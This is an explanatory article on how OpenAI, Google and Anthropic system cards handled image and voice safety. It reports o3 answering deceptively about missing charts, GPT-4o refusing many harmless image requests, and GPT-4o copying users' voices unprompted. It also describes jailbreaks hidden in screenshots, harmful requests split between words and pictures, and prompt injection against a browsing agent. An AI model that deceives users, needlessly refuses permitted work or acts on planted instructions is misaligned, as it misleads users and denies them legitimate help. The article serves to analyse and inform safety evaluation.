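# How developers' system cards handled image and voice safety at release

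## Where a safety fix can sit in an image or voice model

A system card is a document, published at or near release, in which an AI developer describes a model's risks, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have issued them for models that read photographs, hold spoken conversations or produce pictures. Many of the safeguards they describe are outside the model. Some are separate programs that check inputs and outputs, and others are a line of instructions or a feature left out of an app. The location matters because a safeguard outside the model no longer applies when someone reaches the model by a route that skips it, whereas the effects of training remain in the model.

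Model cards began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), a paper by nine researchers, most of them at Google. It proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of its intended uses, the uses to avoid, the test data, and the model's performance broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. The paper included sample cards for a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector. The researchers objected that errors in commercial systems, such as face recognition that worked worse on darker-skinned women, had come to light only after the products were in use.

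Mitchell and colleagues left the writing of a model card to whoever releases the model and did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. System cards still let the developer write about its own product, pick the tests and decide how much to disclose.

Strictly, a model card covers only the model, while a system card also covers the software around it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, notes that the two overlap in practice. Google calls its documents model cards, as Anthropic did at first; "system card" here means both. OpenAI's eighteen-page *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) credits Mitchell's model cards and the system cards Meta introduced in 2022 in a footnote.

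The main launches were these:

- March 2023: OpenAI gives early users access to GPT-4V, the form of GPT-4 that accepts images.
- 25 September 2023: OpenAI publishes the GPT-4V card as it opens the feature to a broad public.
- December 2023: Google announces Gemini, its family of multimodal models.
- 4 March 2024: Anthropic announces Claude 3, which accepts images, according to Roboflow's *First Impressions with the Claude 3 Opus Vision API*.
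- 8 August 2024: the date on OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), about a model that takes in and produces speech.
- 3 August 2026: Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, describe GPT-Live, OpenAI's third generation of voice system.

### How an image or a sound reaches the model

A language model works on tokens, which are small pieces of text that the software turns into lists of numbers. The software also cuts pictures into pieces and turns those into numbers. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide to image input for its Claude models, each piece is a square of 28 by 28 pixels called a visual token. A photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels takes 36 squares across and 36 down, or 1,296 visual tokens, which enter the network together with the words of the user's question. Claude does not receive the file's metadata, so any name it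 gives must come from the picture, the conversation or its training.

A voice system can handle sound in two ways. The older way chains separate programs together. A speech-to-text program transcribes what the user said, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech program reads it aloud. According to Uberti and Malkani, each step adds delay, and tone and pacing are lost along the way. The newer way uses a natively multimodal model, which is one network trained on text together with images, audio or video. OpenAI built GPT-4o this way, so the same network handles every input and output.

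The risks depend on whether a voice system uses a chain of separate models or a single native model. In a chain, the language model doesn't receive the user's voice, so it cannot recognise anyone by it, and a filter between the stages can check all the text the language model receives. A native model receives the user's voice and can also produce one. To apply its existing text filter to GPT-4o, OpenAI has to make a separate transcript of the conversation.

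GPT-Live makes this harder because it listens and speaks at the same time, so the conversation no longer divides into turns. Parts of OpenAI's safety system still require turns, so a server cuts the overlapping talk into messages and keeps the newest one provisional until it is clear who is speaking. Uberti and Malkani write that finalizing a message early fragments the record, while finalizing it late delays the transcript and whatever depends on it. Presumably that includes any filter that reads finished transcripts.

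### One photograph and seven places to stop it

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a stranger and types "Who is this person?" The developer can step in at seven places. Only some of them affect the weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts and that determine its answers.

| Place | When it acts | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Before training starts | Only through the training run that follows |
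| Safety training | After pre-training, usually before release | Yes |
| System prompt | At the start of a conversation | No |
| Input filter | Before the model receives the photo | No |
| Output filter | While or after the model produces its answer | No |
| Product restriction | In the app, the access terms or the feature list | No |
| Usage policy | In the rules that users accept | No |

**Pre-training data.** Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, images or audio. A model trained on hundreds of captioned photographs of a senator can learn to connect the face with the name. If the developer deletes the captions first, the model has much less from which to learn that connection. OpenAI filtered GPT-4o's data to reduce personal information, but it argues that filtering at this stage cannot deal with harms that depend on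 context. The stranger's photograph is a fair example, because the captions that would identify her also teach the model much that nobody objects to.

**Safety training.** After its initial training, a model goes through post-training, which uses chosen examples and ratings to shape how it answers. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make the model refuse or soften certain answers. OpenAI trained GPT-4V to decline requests to identify people and reported that the model did so more than 98% of the time. Such training teaches the model to answer differently, but the link between face and name may well remain in the weights.

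A **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation. Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a page of the instructions used in the Claude apps, includes a prompt that told Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer as if it were "completely face blind", even when shown a photograph of a celebrity. The prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so the same model may behave differently wherever the instruction is absent.

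**Input filter.** A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of the model and can block it or, in some cases, alter it. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, blurred faces in photographs before GPT-4 Turbo with Vision processed them. The model could still use other cues, as Microsoft acknowledged, so a name printed on a shirt might be enough to identify someone. OpenAI's input filter for GPT-4V extracted any writing in a picture and scored it for harmful content, to stop users from getting a forbidden request past the text filter by photographing it.

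An **output filter** checks the model's answer. For the stranger's photograph, it would have to detect that the model had produced a person's name and withhold it. OpenAI used an output filter on GPT-4o's speech to cut off any voice other than the preset one.

A **product restriction** is a limit set by the app, the access terms or the list of features. In 2023 Google's chatbot Bard deleted uploaded photographs of people, The Decoder reported. This was only partly a product restriction, because a program first had to detect a person in the photograph. In a purer case, Anthropic does not offer image generation in Claude, so nobody can use Claude to make a fake photograph of the stranger.

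**Usage policy.** Anthropic's guide refers readers to its usage policy in the same line that tells them Claude refuses to name people. A written rule cannot stop an upload by itself, but it gives the company grounds to act against a user if the company notices the breach.

Developers usually combine several of these. In the GPT-4V card, OpenAI separates "model-level" from "system-level" mitigations, which roughly matches the split between the first two rows of the table and the rest.

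### Three meanings of "retraining"

A company that says it has retrained a model may have done any of three things, and they differ greatly in cost and effect.

The developer may have retrained the model from scratch. That produces entirely new weights, so the developer must also repeat all the post-training.

Much more often, OpenAI has done further post-training on new examples, which adjusts the existing weights. OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4V in 2022 and strengthened the model's refusals before the 2023 launch by adding examples that combined pictures with text to the post-training. To train the model to refuse to judge a person's character from a photograph, OpenAI used examples from testers' attempts to provoke such judgments, after people had reviewed them.

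Developers have also removed data before training. This affects only models trained afterward, and any existing model keeps what it learned from the data. When OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 3, it began letting people opt their pictures out of training. It then made digital fingerprints of those pictures and used them to remove every copy from the training data for GPT-4o.

### The vocabulary of the tests

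In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave before release. The refusal rate is the share of test requests that the model declines. A high rate is good only if those requests should have been refused, so developers also look for over-refusal, which is declining or blocking a request that should have been answered. For instance, a filter that blurs all faces also blocks a user who only wants to know whether her friend is smiling.

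Filters are scored on precision, the share of their alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases they catch. If 100 of 1,000 uploads show a face, and a filter raises 110 alarms of which 99 are correct, its precision is 90% and its recall is 99%. A developer can usually raise recall by making the filter more sensitive, but this also causes more false alarms.

An ungrounded inference is a conclusion about a person that the image or recording cannot support, such as how intelligent they are. In the GPT-4o card, sensitive trait attribution is an inference about a speaker that the audio could plausibly support, such as their accent. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for ungrounded inferences and to hedge its answers to requests for sensitive trait attribution. In 2023 OpenAI counted race among the "sensitive traits" that GPT-4V should refuse to infer from a photograph, but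 in 2024 it classed race as an ungrounded inference, because a person's race cannot be determined from their voice.

Safety transfer means that refusals learned in one medium, usually text, carry over to another. If it works well, a developer needs less new safety training for each medium. OpenAI looked for it in GPT-4o by converting written test questions into speech and comparing the answers.

### Telling a trained refusal from a filter

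The cards do not always say which safeguard produced a given refusal, and outsiders have tried to work it out from behaviour.

One clue to where a fix sits is whether a person or the model wrote the refusal. In 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot received a notice that "privacy blur hides faces from Bing chat", as Deccan Herald reported. Someone at Microsoft evidently wrote that sentence for the product. A refusal that the model writes often refers to the picture. The blogger Max Woolf, writing as minimaxir (2025), gave several models a poster for a new Fantastic Four film. Claude Sonnet 4 named the film and added that it could not identify the actors from their appearance alone, a reply that a fixed notice could hardly have given.

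A refusal that looks canned is weak evidence of a separate filter, because a model can be trained to give one. GPT-4.1 answered Woolf's photograph of Barack Obama with "Sorry, I can't help with that", which looks like a filter's message. But OpenAI had trained GPT-4V to give almost exactly that reply to improper questions about people, and had scored refusals as correct in style only if they were short. The reason given in a refusal can also be false. When Woolf sent Mistral Small 3.2 a picture of himself, it replied that it could not identify people in images, although it had named Obama.

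A better clue is whether a model behaves the same in the app and through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software send requests straight to it. Anthropic's app prompts do not apply to its API. When the company first published them, Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, noticed the face-blindness instruction and wondered whether the models might be more capable with faces through the API. Woolf's test the following year bears on this, though it used a newer model. ChatGPT and Claude declined to name Obama in their apps, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 also declined through the API, and Gemini named him by both routes. Woolf found nothing about privacy in the Claude app's then-published prompt either, and concluded that the difference between the companies probably lay in training.

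A filter can also sit behind an API. In *Azure GPT endpoints with vision capabilities have faces in the image blurred* (De Angeli, 2025), a developer asked on a Microsoft forum about the blurred faces he was getting through the API. A Microsoft moderator confirmed that the blurring happened before the image reached the model. Matching behaviour in the app and the API therefore rules out little beyond the app's own prompt and restrictions.

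The decisive test of where a refusal comes from is to switch off the outer layers and repeat the request. If the model still refuses, the refusal comes from its weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run this test on a model whose weights are public, such as Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Outsiders can't run it on GPT, Claude or Gemini, because the weights stay on servers that the developers or their business partners control, and outsiders see only the output after every layer has acted.

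Even the list of layers is incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts*, a newer version of the page, covers one version of the core prompt for current models, used in some chats with web search turned off. Willison found that Claude was following blocks of instructions that Anthropic had not published. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 mentions an "image_reminder" that the company may send to the model during a conversation, but it doesn't include the reminder's text, so readers can't tell whether it concerns faces.

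For closed models, the developer's own account is usually the best evidence of where a fix sits. The GPT-4o card is unusually helpful because OpenAI lists the main voice risks and states for each whether it relied on post-training, a filter or both.

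## GPT-4V: OpenAI's tests and fixes for images sent to the model

OpenAI finished training GPT-4V in 2022, the year before it published the system card. In the card, OpenAI says it trained the model the same way as GPT-4. The model first learned to predict the next word by training on a large collection of text and images, some from the internet and some licensed. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers a model towards answers people prefer.

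Pre-training had therefore ended before early users sent their first photographs in March 2023, so OpenAI could apply what it learned from this early use only through more post-training, a filter or changes to the product.

### The Be My Eyes pilot

Be My Eyes, which makes tools for people who are blind or have low vision, worked with OpenAI to build Be My AI. The tool used GPT-4V to describe photographs that users took with their phones. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested it between March and early August 2023. By September the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who asked for about 25,000 descriptions a day.

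The testers found that the model made basic errors and stated them with confidence. It assured one tester that a menu included an item that was not there. OpenAI reports that such errors became rarer and milder during the pilot. To address the remaining risk, Be My Eyes told users not to rely on Be My AI to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street, and it let them switch from the AI to a human volunteer.

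According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, which relays a New York Times report, OpenAI blurred faces in the pilot's photographs and switched off descriptions of people, though users could still get descriptions of their surroundings. The model could recognise prominent people, such as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, because its training data included many pictures of them, but it could not recognise people with few pictures online. Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, was also concerned about mistakes, such as the model giving the wrong name for someone it had correctly identified as a chief executive.

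Blind users objected to losing descriptions of people. They wanted to know what they themselves looked like, as well as the people they met and saw in social media posts. Sighted people can learn this by looking around in public or in a mirror. One tester wrote about how much it had meant to get descriptions of family members, including some who had died. OpenAI accepted much of this criticism and wrote in the system card that it was designing safeguards to let Be My Eyes describe faces without naming anyone. It also hoped to find a way for blind users to identify people someday.

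The model has to see a face to describe it, so blurring faces could not let it describe people without naming them. Something else has to keep it from giving the name, which favours a safeguard in training, or at least in instructions and checks on the answer.

OpenAI also gave more than a thousand alpha testers access over three months. It analysed part of their traffic from July and August 2023, mainly to find requests to identify people, give medical advice and solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. In the sample, 20% of prompts asked for a general explanation or description of a picture, with questions such as "what", "where" or "who is this?" OpenAI does not say how many were "who" questions, so the 20% doesn't show how common identification requests were. A more detailed analysis found requests for diagnoses and advice on medication, as well as several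 privacy concerns. OpenAI used the findings to refine its tests and safeguards.

### How OpenAI built the tests

OpenAI ran two kinds of automatic test. One measured the refusal rate, and the other measured accuracy, which is how often the model picked the right answer from five options. Random guessing would score about 20%.

For **person identification**, OpenAI measured both refusals and accuracy. It used photographs of celebrities and members of Congress from public datasets, and pictures of employees to stand in for private and semi-private individuals. It reports a refusal rate of more than 98% and says it could steer the model to an accuracy of 0%. Guessing would score well above zero, so an accuracy of 0% means that the model was declining to choose and is not evidence that it failed to recognise anyone.

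An appendix to the card charts the model's accuracy at identifying people in two settings. In one, the model had to find the person from a reference picture among one or more other pictures. In the other, it had to identify a prominent celebrity or politician from a single picture. Unlike the refusal rate, the chart measures whether the model could identify people. OpenAI had to bring the accuracy down to zero, which implies that it started higher, and The Decoder's example of Altman also suggests this. Post-training therefore probably taught GPT-4V to withhold names it could often have supplied.

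OpenAI also tested how accurately the model recognised **gender, age and race** in public collections of face photographs, and found similar accuracy across demographic groups. It still added refusals for most such requests, reasoning that a tool that is equally accurate for everyone can harm some people more than others, depending on who uses it and for what.

The **ungrounded inference** test used questions such as "who is more dangerous?" or "what job does she have?" about a photograph of a person. Red-teamers had shown the need for this test by making early versions of GPT-4V choose between several options and explain the choice, which often produced explanations containing stereotypes. When asked to advise a woman in a picture, an early version talked about body weight and body positivity, although nobody had mentioned either.

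OpenAI built the test for **harmful requests split between words and picture** from its existing GPT-4 text tests, which covered areas such as self-harm and erotic or violent material. It replaced words in each prompt with up to two "image synonyms", pictures that stand for a word, such as a knife for "kill". OpenAI wanted to know whether users could get around the model's text training by swapping in pictures.

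To test how GPT-4V handles **harmful text inside an image**, OpenAI converted a large set of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) into screenshots. A program that searches typed text for signs of a jailbreak can't detect one in a screenshot, because the words are stored as pixels. OpenAI concluded that it had to rely on the model's own visual ability for these images, though it also added a filter.

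OpenAI tested **location and CAPTCHAs** only for accuracy, using public datasets. It considers both abilities useful but risky. Working out a location from a photograph can help someone find an item or a place, but also a person who doesn't want to be found, and a program that solves CAPTCHAs can get past barriers against bots. OpenAI found that the model could generally name a city but nothing more precise. It lists no refusal training or filter aimed at either ability among its mitigations.

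### Training with pictures in place of words

OpenAI's existing safety training was mostly text, so to extend it to images, OpenAI converted the text examples for illicit behaviour into examples that combine text and images. As a harmless illustration, suppose a rule forbade helping children to steal biscuits, and the text example was "How do I raid the biscuit tin?"

1. GPT-4 reads the example and picks the two most harmful short phrases, here "raid" and "biscuit tin".
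2. OpenAI replaces each phrase with a picture found on the web. The prompt becomes "How do I [picture of a hand in a jar] the [picture of a biscuit tin]?"
3. People check that the new version still means the same thing, and discard poor matches. If the second picture turned out to show a toolbox, the example would go.
4. OpenAI combines the example with various system messages, so that the refusal does not depend on one particular set of standing instructions.

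OpenAI used the resulting examples in post-training to reinforce refusals. It was targeting requests that are harmful only when the words and pictures are read together. In the biscuit prompt, for example, neither the remaining words, "How do I ... the ...?", nor the picture of a tin is objectionable alone.

OpenAI didn't need to replace words with images in the prompts for ungrounded inferences, because the red-teamers' prompts already combined images and text, such as a photograph with the question "What is this person's personality type?" OpenAI does not describe the examples it used to train the model to refuse requests to identify someone.

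The training data closely resembled the test, which weakens the evidence. For both, OpenAI took text prompts and replaced up to two words or phrases with pictures. OpenAI does not say whether it kept the test prompts separate from the training prompts, or whether it tried other ways of splitting a request. A good score shows that the model learned to recognise this pattern, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would handle a request split differently, such as across the panels of a comic strip.

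### The filter for writing in images

The second new safeguard was a filter for text in input images. OpenAI extracted the text with an OCR (optical character recognition) tool, then calculated moderation scores, which estimate how likely a text is to be harmful, for both this text and the text users typed. OpenAI does not give the score at which the system intervened.

The filter and the refusal training cover different cases. The pictures in the biscuit prompt contain no writing, so OCR extracts nothing, the typed words look innocent, and only the model can catch the request. The filter can catch a screenshot of a forbidden question if the OCR tool can read the lettering. If the model could read a distorted or handwritten message that the tool could not, the request would reach the model unflagged, and the trained refusal would be the only remaining safeguard. OpenAI reports no test of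 that case.

OpenAI also reused some older safeguards. The classifiers it had built for GPT-4 continued to monitor text inputs and outputs for enforcement after the fact, and a detector from the image generator DALL-E checked uploaded images for explicit content.

### What the refusal rates measured

The four headline results do not all describe the same thing, because the last one includes safeguards outside the model.

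| Test | Result at launch | What OpenAI tested |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a person | More than 98% refused | The model |
| Illicit advice | 97.2% refused | The model after the added post-training |
| Ungrounded inference | 100% refused | The model after the added post-training |
| Screenshots of disallowed text requests | 100% refused | The model and the refusal system together |

OpenAI's internal target for the screenshots was 100%, and it credits the combination of the model's refusals and the filter for reaching it. Its written account does not give each layer's share. The model might have refused nearly all the screenshots by itself, or the filter might have caught most of them. Users of the finished product would see the same result either way, but the split would matter to anyone who found a kind of image that the filter missed.

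The share of refusals in the short style that OpenAI wanted rose from 44.4% to 72.2% for illicit advice and from 7.5% to 50% for ungrounded inferences. The model declined every request for an ungrounded inference in the test. The added post-training changed the model's behaviour considerably, though the increases reflect the style of refusals more than safety.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts in any of these tests. Some sets may have been small, since 97.2%, 72.2% and 44.4% match 35, 26 and 16 out of 36, and 7.5% matches 3 out of 40. Larger sets could produce the same percentages, so this is a guess. If it is right, the 97.2% reflects a single failure, and a model with a perfect score on 40 prompts could still have a true failure rate of several per cent.

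A bigger gap is that OpenAI reported no test of whether the model refused harmless requests. It conceded that its refusals about people were "fairly broad but imperfect" and called its approach to ungrounded inferences conservative. It hoped later models could answer questions about people when the risk was low. It also left open whether a model should identify a historical figure such as Alan Turing, and whether blind users should get special consideration.

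### Problems that the fixes did not cover

Outside experts red-teamed GPT-4V in several areas, and some of the problems they found, most clearly with hateful content, were not fully fixed at launch. The model usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but it might not refuse when the name was less familiar or the user supplied a symbol instead. It sometimes wrote a song or poem praising a hate figure or a hate group's symbol when shown a picture without a name. It also identified the medieval meaning of the Templar cross but not its adoption by hate groups in the United States.

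The model's safeguards for names did not carry over to pictures. An OCR filter would not help with a symbol that contains no letters. OpenAI added refusals for some obviously harmful requests of this kind but not all, and described the problem as unsolved.

The model sometimes gave both correct and incorrect answers to the same question about a medical scan. It could also confuse left and right. By convention, a scan shows the patient as if facing the viewer, so the patient's left is on the viewer's right, and a mistake here can put a diagnosis on the wrong side of the body. OpenAI responded by stating that the model was unfit for any medical function. The model also misread scientific diagrams, merged labels that were close together and misidentified drugs from drawings of their chemical structure. The order of images could also change its answer. When red-teamers showed it state flags and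 asked which state to move to, it favoured whichever flag came first.

OpenAI did not focus its image tests on weapons. It reused its GPT-4 assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks because it judged that image input did not meaningfully change the model's abilities in those areas. That judgement had changed by 2025, when OpenAI was testing models on picture-based laboratory problems.

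### The cost of refusing: GPT-4o and o1

For GPT-4o, OpenAI built on GPT-4V's image tests and safeguards and put its additional effort into audio. Four months later, the system card for o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, showed that GPT-4o's caution with images led it to refuse some acceptable requests (OpenAI, 2024). The card scored both models on requests that combine text and images, and included the first over-refusal figure published since GPT-4V's launch.

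GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 99% of the time but complied with only 48% of harmless requests. The model o1 scored 96% on both measures, so it gave more unsafe answers than GPT-4o but far fewer needless refusals.

Most users would probably welcome that trade-off, but the unsafe answers were on serious subjects. OpenAI's breakdown covers only sexual exploitation, instructions for self-harm and statements of intent to self-harm. The share of safe answers fell most for self-harm instructions, from 99.2% to 95.1%.

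These numbers are also a reason to doubt the GPT-4V results, since GPT-4o inherited much of that model's image safety work. GPT-4V may have achieved its near-perfect refusal rates partly by refusing requests it should have answered. OpenAI published nothing that would show whether it did. OpenAI acknowledged in the o1 card that setting the right refusal boundary through safety training was an ongoing challenge.

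### Harder tests of identification: o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini reports the most informative results on photographs of people since GPT-4V (OpenAI, 2025). It names post-training as a safeguard against both identification and ungrounded inference. It also divides each test into ordinary prompts and adversarial ones, which try to get around the refusal.

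| Test | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person identification, ordinary | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Person identification, adversarial | 95% | 88% | 77% |
| Ungrounded inference, ordinary | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Ungrounded inference, adversarial | 92% | 81% | 82% |

All three models refused every plain request to identify someone. On adversarial prompts, o1 failed almost a quarter of the time and o3 failed one time in twenty. A model can therefore refuse ordinary requests reliably and still comply when a user persists. OpenAI does not describe the adversarial prompts or say how many there were. For GPT-4V, it gave a single refusal rate for identification requests, above 98%, without saying whether the test included attempts to get around the refusal. If it did not, the rate is little evidence of how the model would respond to determined users.

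The same card reports scores for the sexual and self-harm categories used with o1. Both new models scored 99% or 100% on avoiding unsafe answers. OpenAI says the test also covers over-refusal, but this time the table has no over-refusal figures, so readers cannot check whether the improvement came with more refusals of harmless requests.

OpenAI also had outside red-teamers compare models. They wrote conversations with images, saw answers from GPT-4o, o1 and near-final versions of o3 and o4-mini side by side without knowing which was which, and picked the least safe answer. OpenAI turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating method used in chess. The red-teamers generally judged o3 and o4-mini safer than o1, and all the reasoning models safer than GPT-4o. This seems to conflict with the automatic test, where GPT-4o scored 99% and beat o1. The results probably differ because the red-teamers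 kept only conversations in which at least one model had produced something they considered unsafe, which selects for difficult cases in a way that a fixed set of familiar prompts does not.

### New image tests from ChatGPT agent onwards

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) introduced a new set of image tests in July. ChatGPT agent is a version of the model that can browse websites and carry out tasks for the user. The tests cover six categories and again combine a disallowed request with a picture. The agent avoided unsafe output in 97.9% of hate prompts, compared with 93.1% for o3. On extremism it scored 99.1% against 95.8%, and its scores for illicit behaviour, self-harm and erotic content were all about 99%. o3 did slightly better only on attack planning, with 100% against 99.5%.

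Later image tests covered a wider range of harmful subjects, and hate and extremism, where red-teamers had found GPT-4V's responses uneven, now had their own scores. But the image sections of the cards for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra no longer include results for person identification or ungrounded inference, and they have none for location or CAPTCHAs. The models may well still refuse to name strangers, but the published image tests no longer show whether they do.

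ChatGPT agent revived the earlier concern about harmful text in images. The agent can use a visual browser to view web pages as a person would. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants instructions on a page in the hope that the agent will follow them. The harmful text could therefore come from a stranger rather than from the user, who had supplied it with GPT-4V.

OpenAI trained the agent to ignore such instructions and tested the model without its outer defences. In the visual browser, it ignored irrelevant instructions 95% of the time. This fell to 78% when the planted text tried to extract data already in the conversation, and to 67% when the agent would have had to fetch the data first. An earlier agent based on o3 did better on both data-extraction tests, scoring 80% and 75%. OpenAI added monitors, filters and requests for user confirmation around the model, and at launch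 it switched off the agent's memory of past conversations.

### From refusals to safe completions

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI's earlier models learned either to help fully or to refuse outright, depending on the request. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which it had trained to give "safe completions" that are as helpful as possible while keeping the answer itself within the rules. A user who asks about a dangerous subject may get a general explanation without the harmful details. A refusal rate like the ones OpenAI published for GPT-4V would now be misleading, because a model can pass the test without refusing.

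OpenAI reran the ChatGPT agent image tests on GPT-5. The reasoning version generally scored slightly higher than o3, and the faster version matched GPT-4o or scored slightly higher. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports the same tests for an update to the model.

The GPT-5 card includes another image test, similar to the case of the Be My Eyes tester and the missing menu item. OpenAI took CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and removed all the charts. An honest response would point out that the charts were missing. OpenAI classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training that withheld something the model needed, such as a picture, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. A filter would have struggled to achieve the same result as this change to the model,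 since an invented description of a chart looks much like a real one.

OpenAI also tested GPT-5 in a multimodal setting on 350 virology problems about laboratory experiments that had gone wrong. Every model in the comparison beat the median human expert's score of 22.1%. In 2023, OpenAI had left biological risk out of its assessment of image input.

By July 2026, OpenAI had narrowed its image tests again. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports on hate, extremism, self-harm and erotic content, but no longer on illicit behaviour or attack planning. Models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 all scored between 96.6% and 99.9%, so the tests can hardly distinguish between them. OpenAI had already replaced its standard text tests with harder ones for that reason.

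Small changes in near-perfect scores can still matter. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 0.5% of the extremism prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of its family, to 2.5%. OpenAI writes that the minor regressions are not statistically significant, but it does not give the number of prompts. If that statement covers this fivefold difference, a standard significance test implies that the set had at most about 300 prompts, too few to detect anything but a large change.

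OpenAI says it ran the text tests in the same card without system-level safeguards. It probably ran the image tests the same way, though it does not repeat this in the vision section. If so, the image scores reflect training alone, unlike the figure for GPT-4V's screenshots, which reflects training and system-level safeguards together.

OpenAI also tried to forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break the rules in ordinary use. It took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model regenerate the final reply, and counted the violations. It found about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns. But OpenAI excluded multimodal conversations, so for images it published only results on prompts chosen to be disallowed. Those results don't measure how often a typical user would get an unsafe answer.

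OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, keeps the image tests from ChatGPT agent and renames the measure "safe completion". Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse in the hate category, but OpenAI calls the difference statistically insignificant. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests, but the card's vision section has no separate figure for over-refusal, which OpenAI did give for o1.

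## GPT-4o: preset voices and refusals to identify speakers

GPT-4V could read images but answered only in text, whereas GPT-4o can also speak, so OpenAI had to control how the model sounded as well as what it said. OpenAI first released GPT-4o with text output only, then opened Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation, to a limited group of alpha users. It published the system card, which describes how it tested the model's voice, on 8 August 2024, after some of these users had started talking to the model.

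In the card, OpenAI concentrates on the voice feature in ChatGPT. Outside testers were still red-teaming the API version when the card came out.

### Why the model can speak in any voice

In the older chain of programs, a text-to-speech program reads every answer in a voice the developer picked. GPT-4o has no such program. It builds an answer piece by piece, predicting each piece from everything before it. When the answer is speech, the pieces are sound, and a voice is a pattern that runs through them. The model learned from recordings of presumably many speakers, so it can continue many such patterns.

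OpenAI deliberately uses GPT-4o's ability to copy voices to produce the preset voices. In the audio examples for post-training, the system prompt contains a sample of the chosen voice, and the model learns to answer in that voice. OpenAI could hardly have trained away this ability without losing the preset voices too.

The model can also copy the user's voice. During testing, OpenAI saw rare cases in which it did this without being asked. In one recording OpenAI published, the model suddenly shouts "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice much like the red-teamer's.

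OpenAI linked some of these cases to very short, often inaudible messages from the user, such as a cough or a moment of noise from someone using the app hands-free in a car. Spoken conversations have more turns than typed ones, and more of those turns are cut off or malformed. OpenAI does not explain how a malformed turn leads to imitation. The model probably has to infer from the sound whose turn it is, so after a brief noise it may be as likely to generate more of the user's speech as the assistant's answer.

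OpenAI worried more about deliberate misuse. If users could upload a clip of someone and have GPT-4o speak in that person's voice, they could use the imitation for fraud or to spread false statements. OpenAI already knew of this problem from Voice Engine, its tool for making synthetic speech from a short recording.

### Four rounds of red-teaming

More than 100 people from outside the company tested GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. They spoke 45 languages between them and came from 29 countries. OpenAI divided the work into four phases:

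| Phase | Testers | Input | Output | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Audio, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges |
| 2 | 30 | Audio, images, text | Audio, text | Single exchanges and longer |
| 3 | 65 | Audio, images, text | Audio, images, text | Longer |
| 4 | 65 | Audio, video | Audio | Longer, in real time |

The first group tested an early model still in development. OpenAI added early safety measures for phase 2 and improved ones for phase 3. In phase 4, the testers compared near-final models. The group sizes add up to 170, so some people may have taken part in more than one phase.

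Testers in phase 4 used the real product, Advanced Voice Mode in the iPhone app, while those in the first three phases used an internal tool. OpenAI doesn't say which filters were running in each phase. If the app's filters were on, the phase 4 testers were judging the model and the filters together.

OpenAI turned the testers' findings into automatic tests and, in some cases, synthetic training examples. It also replayed some of the material in different voices. OpenAI learned from the recordings in several languages that its voice filter worked better in some languages than in others.

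### Preset voices in training, then a filter

OpenAI's fix for unauthorised voices has a trained part and a separate program:

1. OpenAI recorded voice actors and created a small set of preset voices. (It withdrew one of them, called Sky.)
2. In post-training, every model answer in the audio examples used the preset voice, so the model learned to treat that voice as the correct one.
3. A separate classifier listens to the output while the model is producing it and compares the speaker with the chosen preset. If they don't match, it blocks the output, and the conversation ends.

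The filter has to work during generation because waiting for the whole answer would delay GPT-4o's reply, which starts after 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person's. But the filter needs some sound before it can judge a voice, so a user might hear the first moment of an imitation. OpenAI does not say how long detection takes.

OpenAI calls unintentional voice generation a remaining weakness of the model and says the filter makes the remaining risk minimal. It reports a measurement of the filter, but it describes the model's departures from the preset voice only as "rare" and gives no figure for how often they happened before or after post-training.

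### What the filter's scores mean

The filter had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1.0 in English. In other languages, which OpenAI sampled from roughly the 20 most spoken, precision was 0.95 and recall was also 1.0. The deviations in the test came from other preset voices, clips in which the model had picked up a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings.

The filter caught every deviation that OpenAI considered "meaningful", which is perfect recall, but OpenAI doesn't define that word or give the number of clips. If the test included 100 deviations, a filter that misses 3% of them would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The hardest case is probably a user who happens to sound like the preset voice, and OpenAI reports nothing on that.

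Precision is harder to interpret because it depends on how many of the test clips were deviations, and OpenAI does not give the mix. Suppose, purely as an assumption, that half of 1,000 clips were deviations:

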